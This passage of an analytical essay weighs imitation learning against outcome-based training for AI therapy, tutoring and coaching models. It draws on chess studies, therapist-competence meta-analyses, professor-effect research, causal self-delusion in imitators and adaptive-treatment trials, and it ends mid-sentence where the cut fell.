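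Chess provided an early example of models outperforming the people they imitated. Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on the written moves of human games from the website Lichess, without telling them the rules. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a sampling temperature close to zero, the first two played at a rating of around 1500, above anyone in their training data. At normal temperature, they lost this advantage.

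Most of the benefit came from a few important positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different places. A model trained to imitate many therapists might likewise avoid individual lapses, such as a careless remark at the end of a long day.

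The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves and think this is the likely reason. They also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability. Chess programs had beaten the world champion decades earlier, but they did so by searching through possible moves.

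Taking a vote is harder with replies in a conversation than with moves in chess, because people can say the same thing in countless ways. Suppose the coaches who rehearse begin with 100 different sentences, all equally common, so that each has a probability of 0.79%. If the few coaches who persuade all use one stock sentence, its probability is 1%, and a model that picks the most probable sentence will persuade. A developer would have to group replies by purpose, perhaps with a catalog of decisions like the one the Bridge researchers built with math teachers.

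### Errors a profession shares

Therapists read the same manuals, and teachers go through similar training. When the manuals or training are wrong, practitioners make the same mistakes, and adding more practitioners to the data doesn't correct them.

Suppose the five practitioners are again each right 70% of the time, but in 20% of cases their shared training leads all of them to the wrong answer. In the remaining cases, each is independently right 87.5% of the time, which keeps the overall figure at 70%. A majority of the five is now right about 79% of the time instead of 84%. Adding more practitioners with the same training can't raise this above 80%, because all of them are wrong in the other 20% of cases.

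In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional facts, had simulated experts write about it, and trained GPT-2 on the results. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. The experts' mistakes were random, so about 20 of them agreed on each right answer while the rest were spread across many wrong ones. Abreu and colleagues note that real people often share misconceptions, which means that the most common answer can be wrong.

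They describe another way to outperform every expert, which works if people speak mostly about what they know. Suppose an anxiety specialist makes good decisions in 90% of anxiety cases and 60% of grief cases, while a grief counselor does the reverse. With equal numbers of both cases, each is right 75% of the time. If 90% of the recordings about each problem come from the right specialist, a model that copies the recordings is right in

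0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87

or 87% of cases, even at normal temperature. This doesn't contradict the ceiling that Zhang and colleagues proved, because their proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to handle each case. Referrals between specialists may therefore make an archive of sessions more valuable.

A model can also combine knowledge from several experts when no one of them has all of it. For example, one practitioner may know that a patient's medication disturbs sleep, and another that poor sleep makes a particular exercise harder. A model that has learned both facts could suggest postponing the exercise. Abreu and colleagues studied this with questions that required two facts from different experts. None of these routes corrects a belief that everyone in the data holds and nobody contradicts.

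### Evidence from therapy and tutoring dialogues

*The Thinking Therapist* (Tahir, 2025) directly compares training methods using acceptance and commitment therapy, which aims to change how people relate to difficult thoughts instead of eliminating them. Tahir had a large language model write 100 sessions between a therapist and invented patients, then kept the 50 that scored best on empathy and fidelity to the therapy. These sessions supplied 1,250 replies for training a small model, Llama 3.2 3B.

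Tahir trained one version by supervised fine-tuning, which is imitation, and another by preference optimization, which makes a preferred reply more likely than a rejected one. Tahir also trained each version to write out its reasoning before replying. Every version then held sessions with the same 150 simulated patients, and a language model tuned on human ratings scored the transcripts.

| Training | Fidelity | Fidelity with reasoning | Empathy | Empathy with reasoning |
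|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 26.26 | 26.87 | 5.45 | 5.29 |
| Imitation | 22.12 | 24.79 | 4.72 | 5.07 |
| Preference optimization | 29.48 | 29.56 | 5.76 | 5.68 |

Imitation made the model worse than it was before training, while preference optimization made it better. Tahir suggests that imitation taught the model the content of the example sessions, whereas preferences taught it the manner of a therapist. But Tahir also says the models trained by imitation probably overfitted to the small set of examples, and expects more varied data to narrow the gap. Tahir doesn't explain where the rejected replies came from, so it is hard to know what the preferences added.

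Written reasoning raised the imitating model's fidelity by 2.68 points but made no significant difference to the model trained on preferences. This fits the idea behind Bridge that imitation works better when the examples include the reasons for a decision as well as the words.

Neither method used patient outcomes. The patients were simulated, each session was independent of the others, and the therapist the models imitated was another language model. The comparison shows that imitation from a small set of examples can go badly, as it also did in the TherapyGym experiment, but it can't show whether training on outcomes would help real patients more.

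Training a model to imitate tutoring dialogues can weaken abilities it already has. According to the survey by Adak and colleagues, Sonkar and colleagues (2024) found that training models on dialogues between students and tutors reduced their factual accuracy, reasoning, truthfulness and common sense. This may be because such dialogues contain students' mistakes and many tutor replies that deliberately withhold the answer. Even a tutor that asks good questions needs these abilities to recognize wrong answers.

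Newer work is more encouraging about teaching behavior. According to the same survey, a 2026 project called ConvoLearn trained a model on long tutoring dialogues, updating only a small part of it, and increased behavior that helps students build knowledge. Another 2026 project, CoDAE, adds teaching guidance to dialogues so that models learn to resist requests for the answer and adapt better to the student. Adak and colleagues conclude that supervised training teaches the form of tutoring but not how to balance its competing goals. Better examples may fix some of the problems that Sonkar and colleagues found, but a model that behaves more like a teacher may still have lost knowledge.

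### An experiment that could settle the question

Tutoring is the easiest place to test these claims because a course can end with an exam. Researchers could record skilled tutors teaching by text, train a model to imitate them, and then train a copy of that model further on students' later results. They would randomly assign new students to the human tutors, the imitating model or the outcome-trained model. Months later, the students would all take an exam that outsiders wrote and graded.

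Researchers would need about 700 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, the effect in the Taipei trial. They would also need to compare the model with the best tutors, not only the average one. With 50 students per tutor, luck alone would spread the tutors' average scores by about 0.14 standard deviations, so the top-ranked tutor might just have been lucky. Researchers could therefore identify the best tutors in one term and compare them with the model in the next.

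If compounding error is the main problem, the imitating model should fall further behind the tutors in longer sessions, and corrections collected with DAgger should reduce the gap. If the model removes individual tutors' errors, it should beat the average tutor, and perhaps the best one, when sampled at a low temperature. The researchers could randomly vary session length and temperature within the imitation group.

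The exam needs to come late because immediate success and lasting learning don't always occur together, as Adak and colleagues note in their review of field studies. Researchers should also record how much students use the tutor, because a model that few students talk to would score poorly however well it taught. In one deployment, long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, did not automatically lead to real tutoring conversations.

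To test for errors that tutors share, the course could include topics where earlier trials found that the tutors' usual explanation works badly. Imitation should fail on those topics even if it does well elsewhere. If the outcome-trained model did better only on those topics, developers would have a reason to keep imitation for most of the course and use outcomes to find the lessons that the whole profession teaches badly.

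## How reliable the practitioners are

A model that imitates practitioners learns their mistakes along with their skills, so a developer needs to know how good the practitioners' judgment is. When help takes months to work, practitioners have to predict what will benefit someone later, which is harder than telling what goes well in the session.

### When experience leads to good judgment

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could foresee how each would perform, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would go and acted on it successfully. Despite these opposite experiences, Kahneman and Klein agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009)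 that a professional's intuition deserves trust if the situation offers cues that reliably indicate what is happening or what will follow, and if the professional has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain to researchers how they did it. Skill can also develop when outcomes are uncertain. Poker players, for example, learn which bets are good even though they lose many of them. But confidence is weak evidence of skill, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition that isn't based on skill.

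Kahneman and Klein cite psychotherapists as an example of professionals who may be expert in only part of their work. Therapists get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, but the feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A therapist may know very well what will calm a patient this afternoon but much less about what will prevent a relapse next year, and the case for imitating therapists depends on their knowing how to prevent the relapse.

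Practitioners can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them and made his predictions come true. A therapist who cuts exposure exercises short can make a similar mistake. The patient remains afraid, and the therapist concludes that the patient was too fragile to continue.

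Expert approval depends on long-term judgment even more directly than imitation does, because the expert has to forecast whether an action will help. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with those of simple formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Many of the formulas' forecasts were wrong too, which suggests that the outcomes were hard for anyone to predict and that the experts were not simply careless.

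### Therapists' skill and patients' outcomes

Researchers can test therapists' skill by having trained raters score recordings of therapy and comparing the scores with how patients fared. The raters usually score how closely the therapist follows the treatment (adherence) or how skillfully the therapist delivers it (competence).

In *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome*, Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010) combined 32 samples of patients. The correlation between therapists' scores and patients' outcomes was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. Webb and colleagues thought adherence and competence might play little part in relieving symptoms, but warned that the studies varied too much for the averages to settle the question.

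*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) is a newer meta-analysis of 62 studies and 8,210 patients. It separates studies that accounted for differences between therapists from studies that didn't. The distinction matters because some therapists get better results for reasons other than technique, such as warmth. If raters also give these therapists high marks for technique, an effect of warmth can look like an effect of technique in studies that don't account for the therapist.

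| What the raters scored | Correlation, therapist ignored | Correlation, therapist accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Competence | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Integrity | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Integrity combines adherence and competence with a check that the therapist isn't mixing in other treatments. Both of its correlations were statistically significant, but each came from only three studies, and researchers define integrity inconsistently.

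The correlation of 0.17 for competence was also significant. At that correlation, a patient whose therapist scores in the top half for competence has roughly a 55% chance of a better-than-median outcome. The correlation of 0.03 comes from seven studies with 517 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so these studies can't rule out a true correlation of 0.17.

These figures bear on TherapyGym, which rewarded a model for its scores on a scale of competence in cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). The relationship between competence and outcomes may be stronger in CBT. Power and colleagues cite Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues' meta-analysis of seven CBT studies, in which competence correlated at 0.24 with outcomes in general and at 0.38 with depression outcomes. A reward for competence may therefore be a reasonable proxy when a chatbot treats depression with CBT.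 Such a reward would be much harder to justify in treatments for substance use, where Power and colleagues found a negative correlation.

### Why a weak correlation doesn't make skill useless

Most of these studies compared therapists of fairly similar skill, because researchers running clinical trials train therapists, supervise them and check their recordings. Power and colleagues expect skill to vary more in routine care, where the correlation could be stronger.

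A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If *r* is the correlation among all therapists, and a trial reduces the spread of skill to a fraction *k* of its usual size, the correlation in the trial is

r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

If *r* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.4, r′ is about 0.17, so a moderately strong relationship among therapists in general would look weak among the therapists in the trial.

Inconsistent ratings weaken the correlation further. Muse (2013) gives the poor reliability of existing methods for assessing CBT competence as one possible reason for the mixed results. In the TherapyGym study, two clinicians' scores correlated at 0.58. If competence ratings have that reliability and outcome measures have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.25 between competence and outcomes will appear as 0.17.

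Therapists may also work harder with patients who need more help. Suppose each unit of skilled effort adds 2 points to a patient's improvement. An easy patient who would improve by 10 points without skilled effort receives 2 units, and a hard patient who would improve by 4 points without it receives 5. Both improve by 14 points, so skilled effort has no relationship with improvement in the records, even though it added 4 points to the easy patient's improvement and 10 to the hard patient's.

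This possibility favors imitation. A model trained on outcomes from these records could learn that skilled effort has no effect. A model trained to imitate the therapist would learn to give harder patients more of that effort, as long as the transcripts showed which patients were harder to treat.

Patients can bias the results in the other direction too. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* notes that when raters rate sessions with real patients, the patient can affect how the therapist behaves. A cooperative patient who does the homework makes it easy to run a tidy session and would probably have recovered well with a less skillful therapist, so the ratings don't establish how much skill matters.

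### Therapists don't reliably improve with experience

If therapists learned from long-term results, we would expect their later patients to do better than their earlier ones. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, followed 170 therapists at the counseling center of a large American university, with an average of nearly five years of data per therapist. The therapists treated 6,591 patients, who filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily functioning before every session. The center assigned patients mainly to whichever therapist had an opening, so experienced therapists didn't routinely get the hardest cases.

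Patients improved by an average of 0.94 standard deviations during treatment, about as much as in clinical trials, though the study had no untreated group for comparison. The average improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations for each year of a therapist's experience. This tiny decline remained when the researchers adjusted for how unwell patients were at the start, how long treatment lasted and how many patients each therapist was seeing. Experience did seem to slightly reduce the number of patients who left after one or two sessions.

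Results improved over time for 67 of the therapists and worsened for the other 103. Many therapists had only a few patients, so luck probably explains much of this difference. When Germer and colleagues (2022) repeated Goldberg and colleagues' analysis on new data, they largely found no association between experience and outcomes.

Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of over 4,000 therapists in which most felt that they had developed professionally over their careers, but they also cite research showing that therapists overestimate how effective they are and fail to recognize patients who are getting worse. A developer therefore shouldn't choose therapists to imitate by their seniority or by how good they think they are.

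The study also estimated that differences between therapists accounted for about 1% of the variation in how much patients at this center improved. Replacing an average therapist with one who was better than about 84% of the others would add only about 0.11 standard deviations to a patient's improvement. Therapists may differ more elsewhere, but here an average therapist would have been nearly as good to imitate as a very good one.

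### Professors who raise grades now or later

Teachers learn quickly whether a class follows an explanation and, within months, how their students do on the exam. They see much less of how those students do in later courses, which other people teach. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) measured student performance in both the initial and later courses at the United States Air Force Academy, using records of 10,534 students from 2000 to 2007.

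The academy is unusually well suited to this research because it assigns students to sections at random, so good students can't choose the best professors. Carrell and West concentrated on introductory calculus. All sections had the same syllabus and exams, and professors divided the grading by question, so that one professor marked a given question for every student. Students then had to take further courses in mathematics, physics and engineering, even if they had done badly in calculus or planned to major in the humanities.

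Professors had small effects on both current and later grades. A professor one standard deviation above average at raising calculus scores raised them by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the equivalent effect on grades in later courses was about the same size. But professors who did more for current grades tended to do less for later ones. Carrell and West ranked the professors by their estimated effects on each, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.68. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked seventh for current grades and sixth in students' ratings of how well the professor helped them learn.

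The negative relationship is less certain than the −0.68 suggests. Carrell and West's statistical model implies a correlation of only about −0.15 between the two effects, and the underlying estimate doesn't differ significantly from zero. The study gives good reason to doubt that raising current grades helps students later, but it is weaker evidence that doing so harms them.

Professors with more than three years of teaching experience scored 0.79 standard deviations below the others on current results and 0.66 above them on later results. Professors students rated highly tended to show the opposite pattern, doing well on current results and poorly on later ones.

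Carrell and West can only speculate about the reasons. Professors saw the exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have kept closely to what it tested while others taught the subject more broadly. Students may also have picked up good or bad study habits in calculus. Or students disappointed by their calculus grade may have worked harder afterward. If so, the professors whose students did well later may not have taught any better, and a model would gain nothing by copying their lessons.

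A developer choosing which teachers to imitate would do better to rank them by their students' results in later courses. Choosing the lessons that led to the best grades on the next exam, or those that students rated highest, could favor teaching to the test.

Coaches are harder to assess than calculus professors because clients with different goals, such as getting a promotion or arguing less at home, can't take a common exam. A coach hears about the past week at the next session, but may hear nothing once the client stops coming. Coaching therefore seems to offer quick feedback on whether clients are pleased and little on whether they change. This is an inference from Kahneman and Klein's conditions. None of these studies measured coaches, and the figures for therapists and professors can't be used in place of that data.

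### Copying only practitioners with good results

Defenders of imitation can answer that a developer could record how each therapist's patients fare and train the model on the best therapists' sessions instead of copying the average practitioner.

*The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites research by Branson and colleagues that found no steady relationship between competence and outcomes, although the most competent 10% of therapists had the best results and the least competent 10% had the worst. Leaving out the least competent therapists could therefore be worthwhile even if a developer can't rank those in the middle.

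Finding the best therapists takes a lot of data. The reliability of a therapist's average result is the share of the variation between therapists' averages that reflects real differences instead of luck. With the variances that Goldberg and colleagues estimated, 0.012 between therapists and 1.21 between patients of the same therapist, the reliability for a therapist with *n* patients is

n / (n + 1.21/0.012) ≈ n / (n + 101)

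The average therapist in the study had 39 patients, which gives a reliability of 0.28. To reach 0.8, a therapist would need about 400 patients, and the busiest one had 360.

Patients of the true top tenth of these therapists would improve by about 0.19 standard deviations more than average. If a developer chose the top tenth based on results from 39 patients each, the expected advantage would fall to about 0.10, because some of the chosen therapists would only have been lucky. Both figures are small compared with the average improvement of 0.94.

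This answer also requires the developer to measure outcomes, which imitation was supposed to avoid. The developer has to decide what to measure and how long to wait, then adjust for differences between patients. A developer with a trustworthy measure could also use it to reward a model directly, so the remaining argument for imitation is that using the measure only to select practitioners limits the damage if the measure is wrong.

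### Copying treatments that trials support

Developers can instead copy a treatment that has worked in randomized trials. Therabot's team did this after a model it had trained on session videos failed. This approach also depends on measured outcomes, but researchers have already collected them and compared treated patients with a control group. Developers don't have to identify the best therapists or wait for new patients to recover.

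The weak correlation between adherence and outcomes is compatible with this approach, because a treatment can work well even if small departures from its manual make little difference. Trials compare patients who received the treatment with patients who didn't. The correlation comes from comparing therapists who all delivered roughly the same treatment, some more faithfully than others.

It does suggest that a model gains little by following the manual more exactly than a competent therapist would. Power and colleagues cite a similar result for younger patients from Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar's *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (2019), which found a correlation of only 0.096 between adherence and outcomes. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* reports that adherence also made no difference to how humanistic therapies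 compared with other therapies.

A trial of a whole treatment doesn't show which remarks helped. The therapists may have contributed something that the manual leaves out, such as knowing when a patient is too upset to start an exercise. Someone who writes dialogues from the manual has to rely on their own judgment for such decisions, and no trial has tested that judgment. The approach also can't be used where no good trials exist. A developer of an AI career coach may find plenty of coaching advice but little evidence about which of it works.

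### Giving practitioners outcome data

A third proposal is to show practitioners how their patients fare, so that they improve before an AI copies them. This would supply some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* points out that therapists don't always get this feedback.

The therapists at the university counseling center could look up each patient's latest questionnaire score throughout treatment and use it as they saw fit, yet on average their results didn't improve over the years. A longitudinal study at another site, which had a clearer system of informative feedback, suggested that therapists can improve with experience, so access to scores alone may not be enough for them to improve.

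One reason may be that a score arrives quickly but is hard to interpret. Rising distress could mean the therapist made a mistake, the patient had a bad week, or exposure therapy is going as planned.

Goldberg and colleagues suggest pairing feedback with deliberate practice, in which therapists would set small goals based on the results of patients at risk of doing badly, rehearse difficult conversations and practice with simulated patients. This is closer to how people learn in fields where they become expert, because therapists could repeat a situation and correct a specific error. Goldberg and colleagues didn't test these suggestions. Every therapist in their study could see the scores, so the study can't show what effect the scores had.

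Feedback may also help the current patient without making the therapist better with the next one. A therapist who sees a worrying score can ask what has gone wrong and change the plan. A model could learn this by imitation only if its training data included the scores.

### Which errors a model would inherit

Imitating even a single person can remove errors caused by inconsistency. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, L. R. Goldberg (not the Goldberg who studied therapists' experience) asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on a personality test. He then built a simple statistical model of each clinician's diagnoses and tried it on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each clinician had a fairly sensible way of weighing the scores but applied it inconsistently.

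Suppose a therapist's usual way of deciding correlates at 0.4 with what helps patients later, and the therapist's actual decisions correlate at 0.7 with that usual way. If the departures are random, the decisions correlate at 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 with what helps. A model that learned the usual way and applied it consistently, by sampling at a low temperature, would reach 0.4. The clinicians' task was much simpler than holding a conversation, so the gain in therapy could be smaller.

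But a model can't get past 0.4 by being more consistent. If the therapist tends to end exposure too early because patients look relieved, the model will learn to do the same, and more consistently than the therapist did.

Careful selection can remove some of these systematic errors. Trials can rule out a treatment that doesn't work, and outcome records can identify the worst practitioners if they have seen enough patients. Results from later courses can identify teachers whose students do well on one exam and then struggle. Selection works in these cases only if somebody measures the result that shows the error and some practitioners avoid making it.

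A model will therefore inherit mistakes whose harm appears after the last measurement, as well as mistakes that every available practitioner makes.

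## Whether imitation can fit the individual

A practice that suits most clients can still be wrong for a particular one. Critics of imitation object that a model trained on thousands of sessions learns what practitioners do on average and has no way to find out what works for the person it is talking to.

Defenders reply that the model learns to respond to each client rather than to an average one, because the loss −log p(u | h) depends on *h*, everything said in the session so far. Suppose coaches rehearse a hard conversation with 95% of clients who have started planning it, and with 40% of clients who are still too frightened to discuss it. If the two groups are equally large, a model that always gives rehearsal a probability of 67.5% has an average loss of 0.63, while a model that gives each group its own correct probability has an average loss of 0.44. Training therefore pushes the model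 to adapt to the client as far as the coaches did.

The model can do this only if *h* contains the information the coaches relied on. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in mental health, describes a generation of therapy chatbots that treat each session as isolated. A therapist's remark in the twelfth session may depend on something the client said in the second, and a model without a memory can't learn the connection. Developers can add earlier sessions to the input, but a model may still use them poorly. Adak and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models responded only weakly to student errors that should have changed the teaching. They also cite Spanish tutors that were instructed to keep to a learner's level but drifted away from it in long conversations.

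### When the therapist knows more than the transcript shows

Missing information causes a worse problem when the model starts to act. Suppose half of a therapist's clients are steady enough to hear a hard truth, and the other half are fragile. She learns which are which in an unrecorded intake interview. She then confronts steady clients in 60% of sessions and never confronts fragile ones.

She confronts clients in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the recorded sessions. A model that imitates her perfectly will also confront 30% of new clients, but its inputs don't show who is steady, so half of the clients it confronts will be fragile.

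The model's next move may be wrong as well. In the recordings, every client who was confronted was steady. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after seeing its effect, makes this exact:

P(steady | confront) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

Someone who sees the therapist confront a client can rightly take this as evidence that the client is steady, because she bases the decision on what she knows about the client. The same inference is wrong when a model confronted the client by chance, since the client is still as likely to be fragile as before. But a model trained to predict the therapist's words makes that inference from its own move and continues as she would with a steady client.

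*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-delusion. In its simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that has learned from the expert but can't see the contents picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true probability is one half.

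The correct calculation treats the model's action as an intervention, written do(confront), which means that the action was chosen without the hidden knowledge. The probability of the action then drops out of Bayes' rule:

P(steady | do(confront)) = P(steady) = 0.5

The model can still learn from how the client reacts. Suppose the therapist mistakenly confronts 5% of fragile clients. Suppose also that steady clients withdraw after 20% of confrontations and fragile clients after 60%. The table shows the probability that a client is steady if the model confronts them repeatedly and they withdraw every time. It assumes that the therapist's decisions depended only on the intake interview.

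| Confrontations followed by withdrawal | Counting the model's own moves as evidence | Counting only the client's reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 25% |
| 2 | 94% | 10% |
| 3 | 98% | 4% |

Each withdrawal divides the odds that a client is steady rather than fragile by 3. But the therapist confronted steady clients 12 times as often as fragile ones, so a model that counts its own confrontations as evidence also multiplies the odds by 12. The odds that the client is steady therefore quadruple each time the model confronts the client and the client withdraws. After three withdrawals, this model would confront the client again with a probability of 59%, compared with 7% for a model that counted only the client's reactions.

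The problem can arise even if a language model never carries out these calculations, because its training rewards predictions that match them. Ortega and colleagues point out that this bias remains however much data there is and however capable the model. It therefore differs from the compounding errors that DAgger was designed to reduce, which come from imperfect copying.

They illustrated this with a gambling task in which one of five slot machines paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The simulated expert knew which machine was best and played it in 60% of rounds. The imitators didn't know, and either counted their own choices as evidence or treated them as interventions. Each method was tested in three runs of 20 rounds. When the imitators counted their choices as evidence, two of the three runs settled on a wrong machine. Over the last five rounds of each run, these imitators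 chose the best machine 5 times out of 15, compared with 14 out of 15 for those that treated their choices as interventions. Three runs per method are only a demonstration, but the results match the mathematical prediction.

The effect can be small in practice. If clients' first few messages make it obvious that they are fragile, the model has the same information as the therapist and the two calculations agree. The danger is greatest with reserved clients, who give the model little information.

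### How to correct the inference

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that works much like DAgger. The model leads the conversation, and at each turn an expert writes what she would have said. Unlike in DAgger, the expert must have the hidden information, in this case whether the client is steady.

When the untrained model confronts clients at random, about half of them will be fragile, and the expert will write something to repair the damage. A confrontation by the model then no longer predicts that the expert will press on, so the model learns to rely on the client's reaction. Simulated clients would suit this method because a developer could decide which ones are fragile and tell only the expert.

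Learning to adapt to each client from recordings alone is an open problem, according to Ortega and colleagues. Once the model says something the therapist didn't, the rest of the recording no longer shows how the client would respond. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's words doesn't help, because that client may have been a different kind of person. Developers can instead record what the therapist knew, such as her intake notes, and give the model the same kind of information about each new client.

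Even a model that makes the correct inference would start by confronting some fragile clients. A sensible therapist who didn't have the intake interview would first ask a few careful questions. The therapist in the recordings never needed to ask them, so the model can't learn to ask them by imitating her.

Copying only successful sessions makes matters slightly worse. Suppose 90% of steady clients improve if the therapist confronts them and 70% if she doesn't, while 10% of fragile clients improve if she confronts them and 40% if she doesn't. For the earlier therapist, who never confronts fragile clients, 90% of sessions with a confrontation succeed, against 49% of the others. Confrontations therefore make up 44% of her successful sessions, up from 30% of all sessions, and a model that imitates only the successes will confront fragile clients more often than one that imitates every session.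 The table shows how many clients would improve under each approach.

| Approach | Clients who improve |
|---|---|
| The therapist, who knows who is steady | 61% |
| Imitating all her sessions | 53.5% |
| Imitating only her successful sessions | 52.8% |
| Never confronting anyone | 55% |
| Asking first, then confronting every steady client | 65% |

Outcome optimization could lead the model to the last two approaches. If the model tried confrontation on randomly chosen clients, only 50% of them would improve, so training would discourage it. If a question reliably revealed who was steady, training would reward the model for asking it. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a model trained on outcomes can learn to gather information that the human practitioners already had.

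### Allocating therapists' time

*Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Newman and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known trial of this idea in psychological treatment. The trial offered ten weeks of cognitive behavioral therapy for pain to 278 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients with chronic back pain. It used reinforcement learning to decide how much of a therapist's time each patient should get.

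Patients in the comparison group could have a 45-minute telephone session with a therapist every week. The others answered a short automated call every day. The system used their answers to recommend one of three options for the following week: a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or a recorded message from the therapist.

In the protocol, published under the same title, Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016) planned to use patients' daily step counts as the reward. They chose steps because the therapy tries to increase walking and a pedometer can measure it. The planned algorithm, LinUCB, estimates how well each option will work for a patient in a given condition and gives some extra weight to options it has little data on. It would learn from the patient's own responses and those of similar patients. Experts could overrule it. One suggested rule would give two long sessions to any patient whose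 activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row, whatever the algorithm recommended.

The researchers judged the program by a disability questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, with lower scores better. According to the abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints, the adaptive program group scored 0.72 points lower than the comparison group after three months (95% confidence interval −2.06 to 0.62) and 1.24 points lower after six (−2.48 to 0). The trial was designed to show that the adaptive program was not appreciably worse, and it met that standard both times. After six months, 37% of patients in the adaptive program had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of the comparison group. The adaptive program used less than half as much therapist time.

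This is good evidence that the program as a whole worked, but it doesn't show that fitting the treatment to each patient was the reason. The adaptive group also had daily calls and shorter sessions, and 82% of its patients completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% in the other group. Lighter contact may suit many veterans. ReachMD describes another trial in the same health system in which a self-directed pain program with weekly recorded feedback did better than therapy delivered by clinicians. A comparison group that received the same mix of sessions in random order would show how much the algorithm's choices mattered.

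### Choosing the next problem

The Taipei trial by Chung and colleagues isolates adaptation better, because its groups differed only in how the platform chose practice problems. One group solved problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard within each module. The other group, for which an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem, scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the unassisted exam after five months (p < 0.05).

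The algorithm estimates three hidden quantities for each student: how many serious attempts they need at first, how few they will eventually need, and how fast they get there. Its formula for the expected number of attempts after a problem of difficulty *a* is

Eₜ₊₁ = c + (Eₜ − c) · exp(−τ(1.2 + a))

where *c* is the number the student will eventually need, τ is their learning speed, and *a* runs from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard.

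Suppose a student needs 4 attempts now and will eventually need 1, but might be a fast learner (τ = 0.5) or a slow one (τ = 0.1). After a medium problem (*a* = 1), the formula gives 2.0 for a fast learner and 3.4 for a slow one. The algorithm then adjusts for the problem's difficulty, which brings the predicted number of observed attempts to about 3.6 and 6.1, respectively. If the student takes 3, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a fast learner from 50% to 72%. A language model reads the student's code and counts only attempts that change something important, since students often resubmit after fixing a typo.

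The calculation counts the student's response as evidence, but not the algorithm's choice of a medium problem. It therefore treats the algorithm's choices as interventions and avoids the mistake of the model that kept confronting its clients.

The aim was mastery, but the reward was for matching each problem's difficulty to the student's estimated skill. Experts used data from a pilot study to set the desired pace. In the example, they would want a fast learner to get a hard problem next and a slow learner to get an easy one.

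Both groups completed about the same number of problems. Chung and colleagues' analysis suggests that the adaptive group did better because its students spent more time on the platform and made more attempts. Study time was not randomly assigned, so this explanation is tentative. The adaptive group also faced harder problems on average. The researchers doubt that this explains the gain, but they rely on pilot data from only 28 students, so a harder fixed sequence might have produced part of the gain.

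Piette's and Chung's systems both chose among options that people had prepared or checked. Piette's system picked a type of session whose content came from established pain programs. Chung's picked the difficulty level of problems that GPT-4o had drafted and teaching assistants had edited. Neither had the freedom of a chatbot, which writes every remark itself and could fit even manipulation to a vulnerable user. The trials support a more limited design, in which a model learns several kinds of session by imitation and outcomes determine which kind each client gets.

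### Matching patients to treatments

A simpler way to personalize treatment is to predict, before it starts, which treatment will suit a patient. According to Piette and colleagues' protocol, DeRubeis and colleagues found characteristics that indicate whether a patient is likely to do better with antidepressants or cognitive behavioral therapy. Piette and colleagues consider the benefits of such tailoring modest so far, partly because it relied on intake surveys or occasional meetings and couldn't respond as patients changed. Asking patients what they want isn't a reliable way to tailor treatment. In one study the protocol cites, training in coping skills worked no better when therapists tailored it to what patients thought beforehand that they wanted.

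A small calculation shows why the benefits of matching can be modest even when people differ a lot. Suppose half of all patients would do 0.4 standard deviations better with medication, and the other half would do 0.4 better with therapy. Perfect matching would improve the average result by 0.2 standard deviations compared with tossing a coin. If the prediction is right for 60% of patients, the improvement is only

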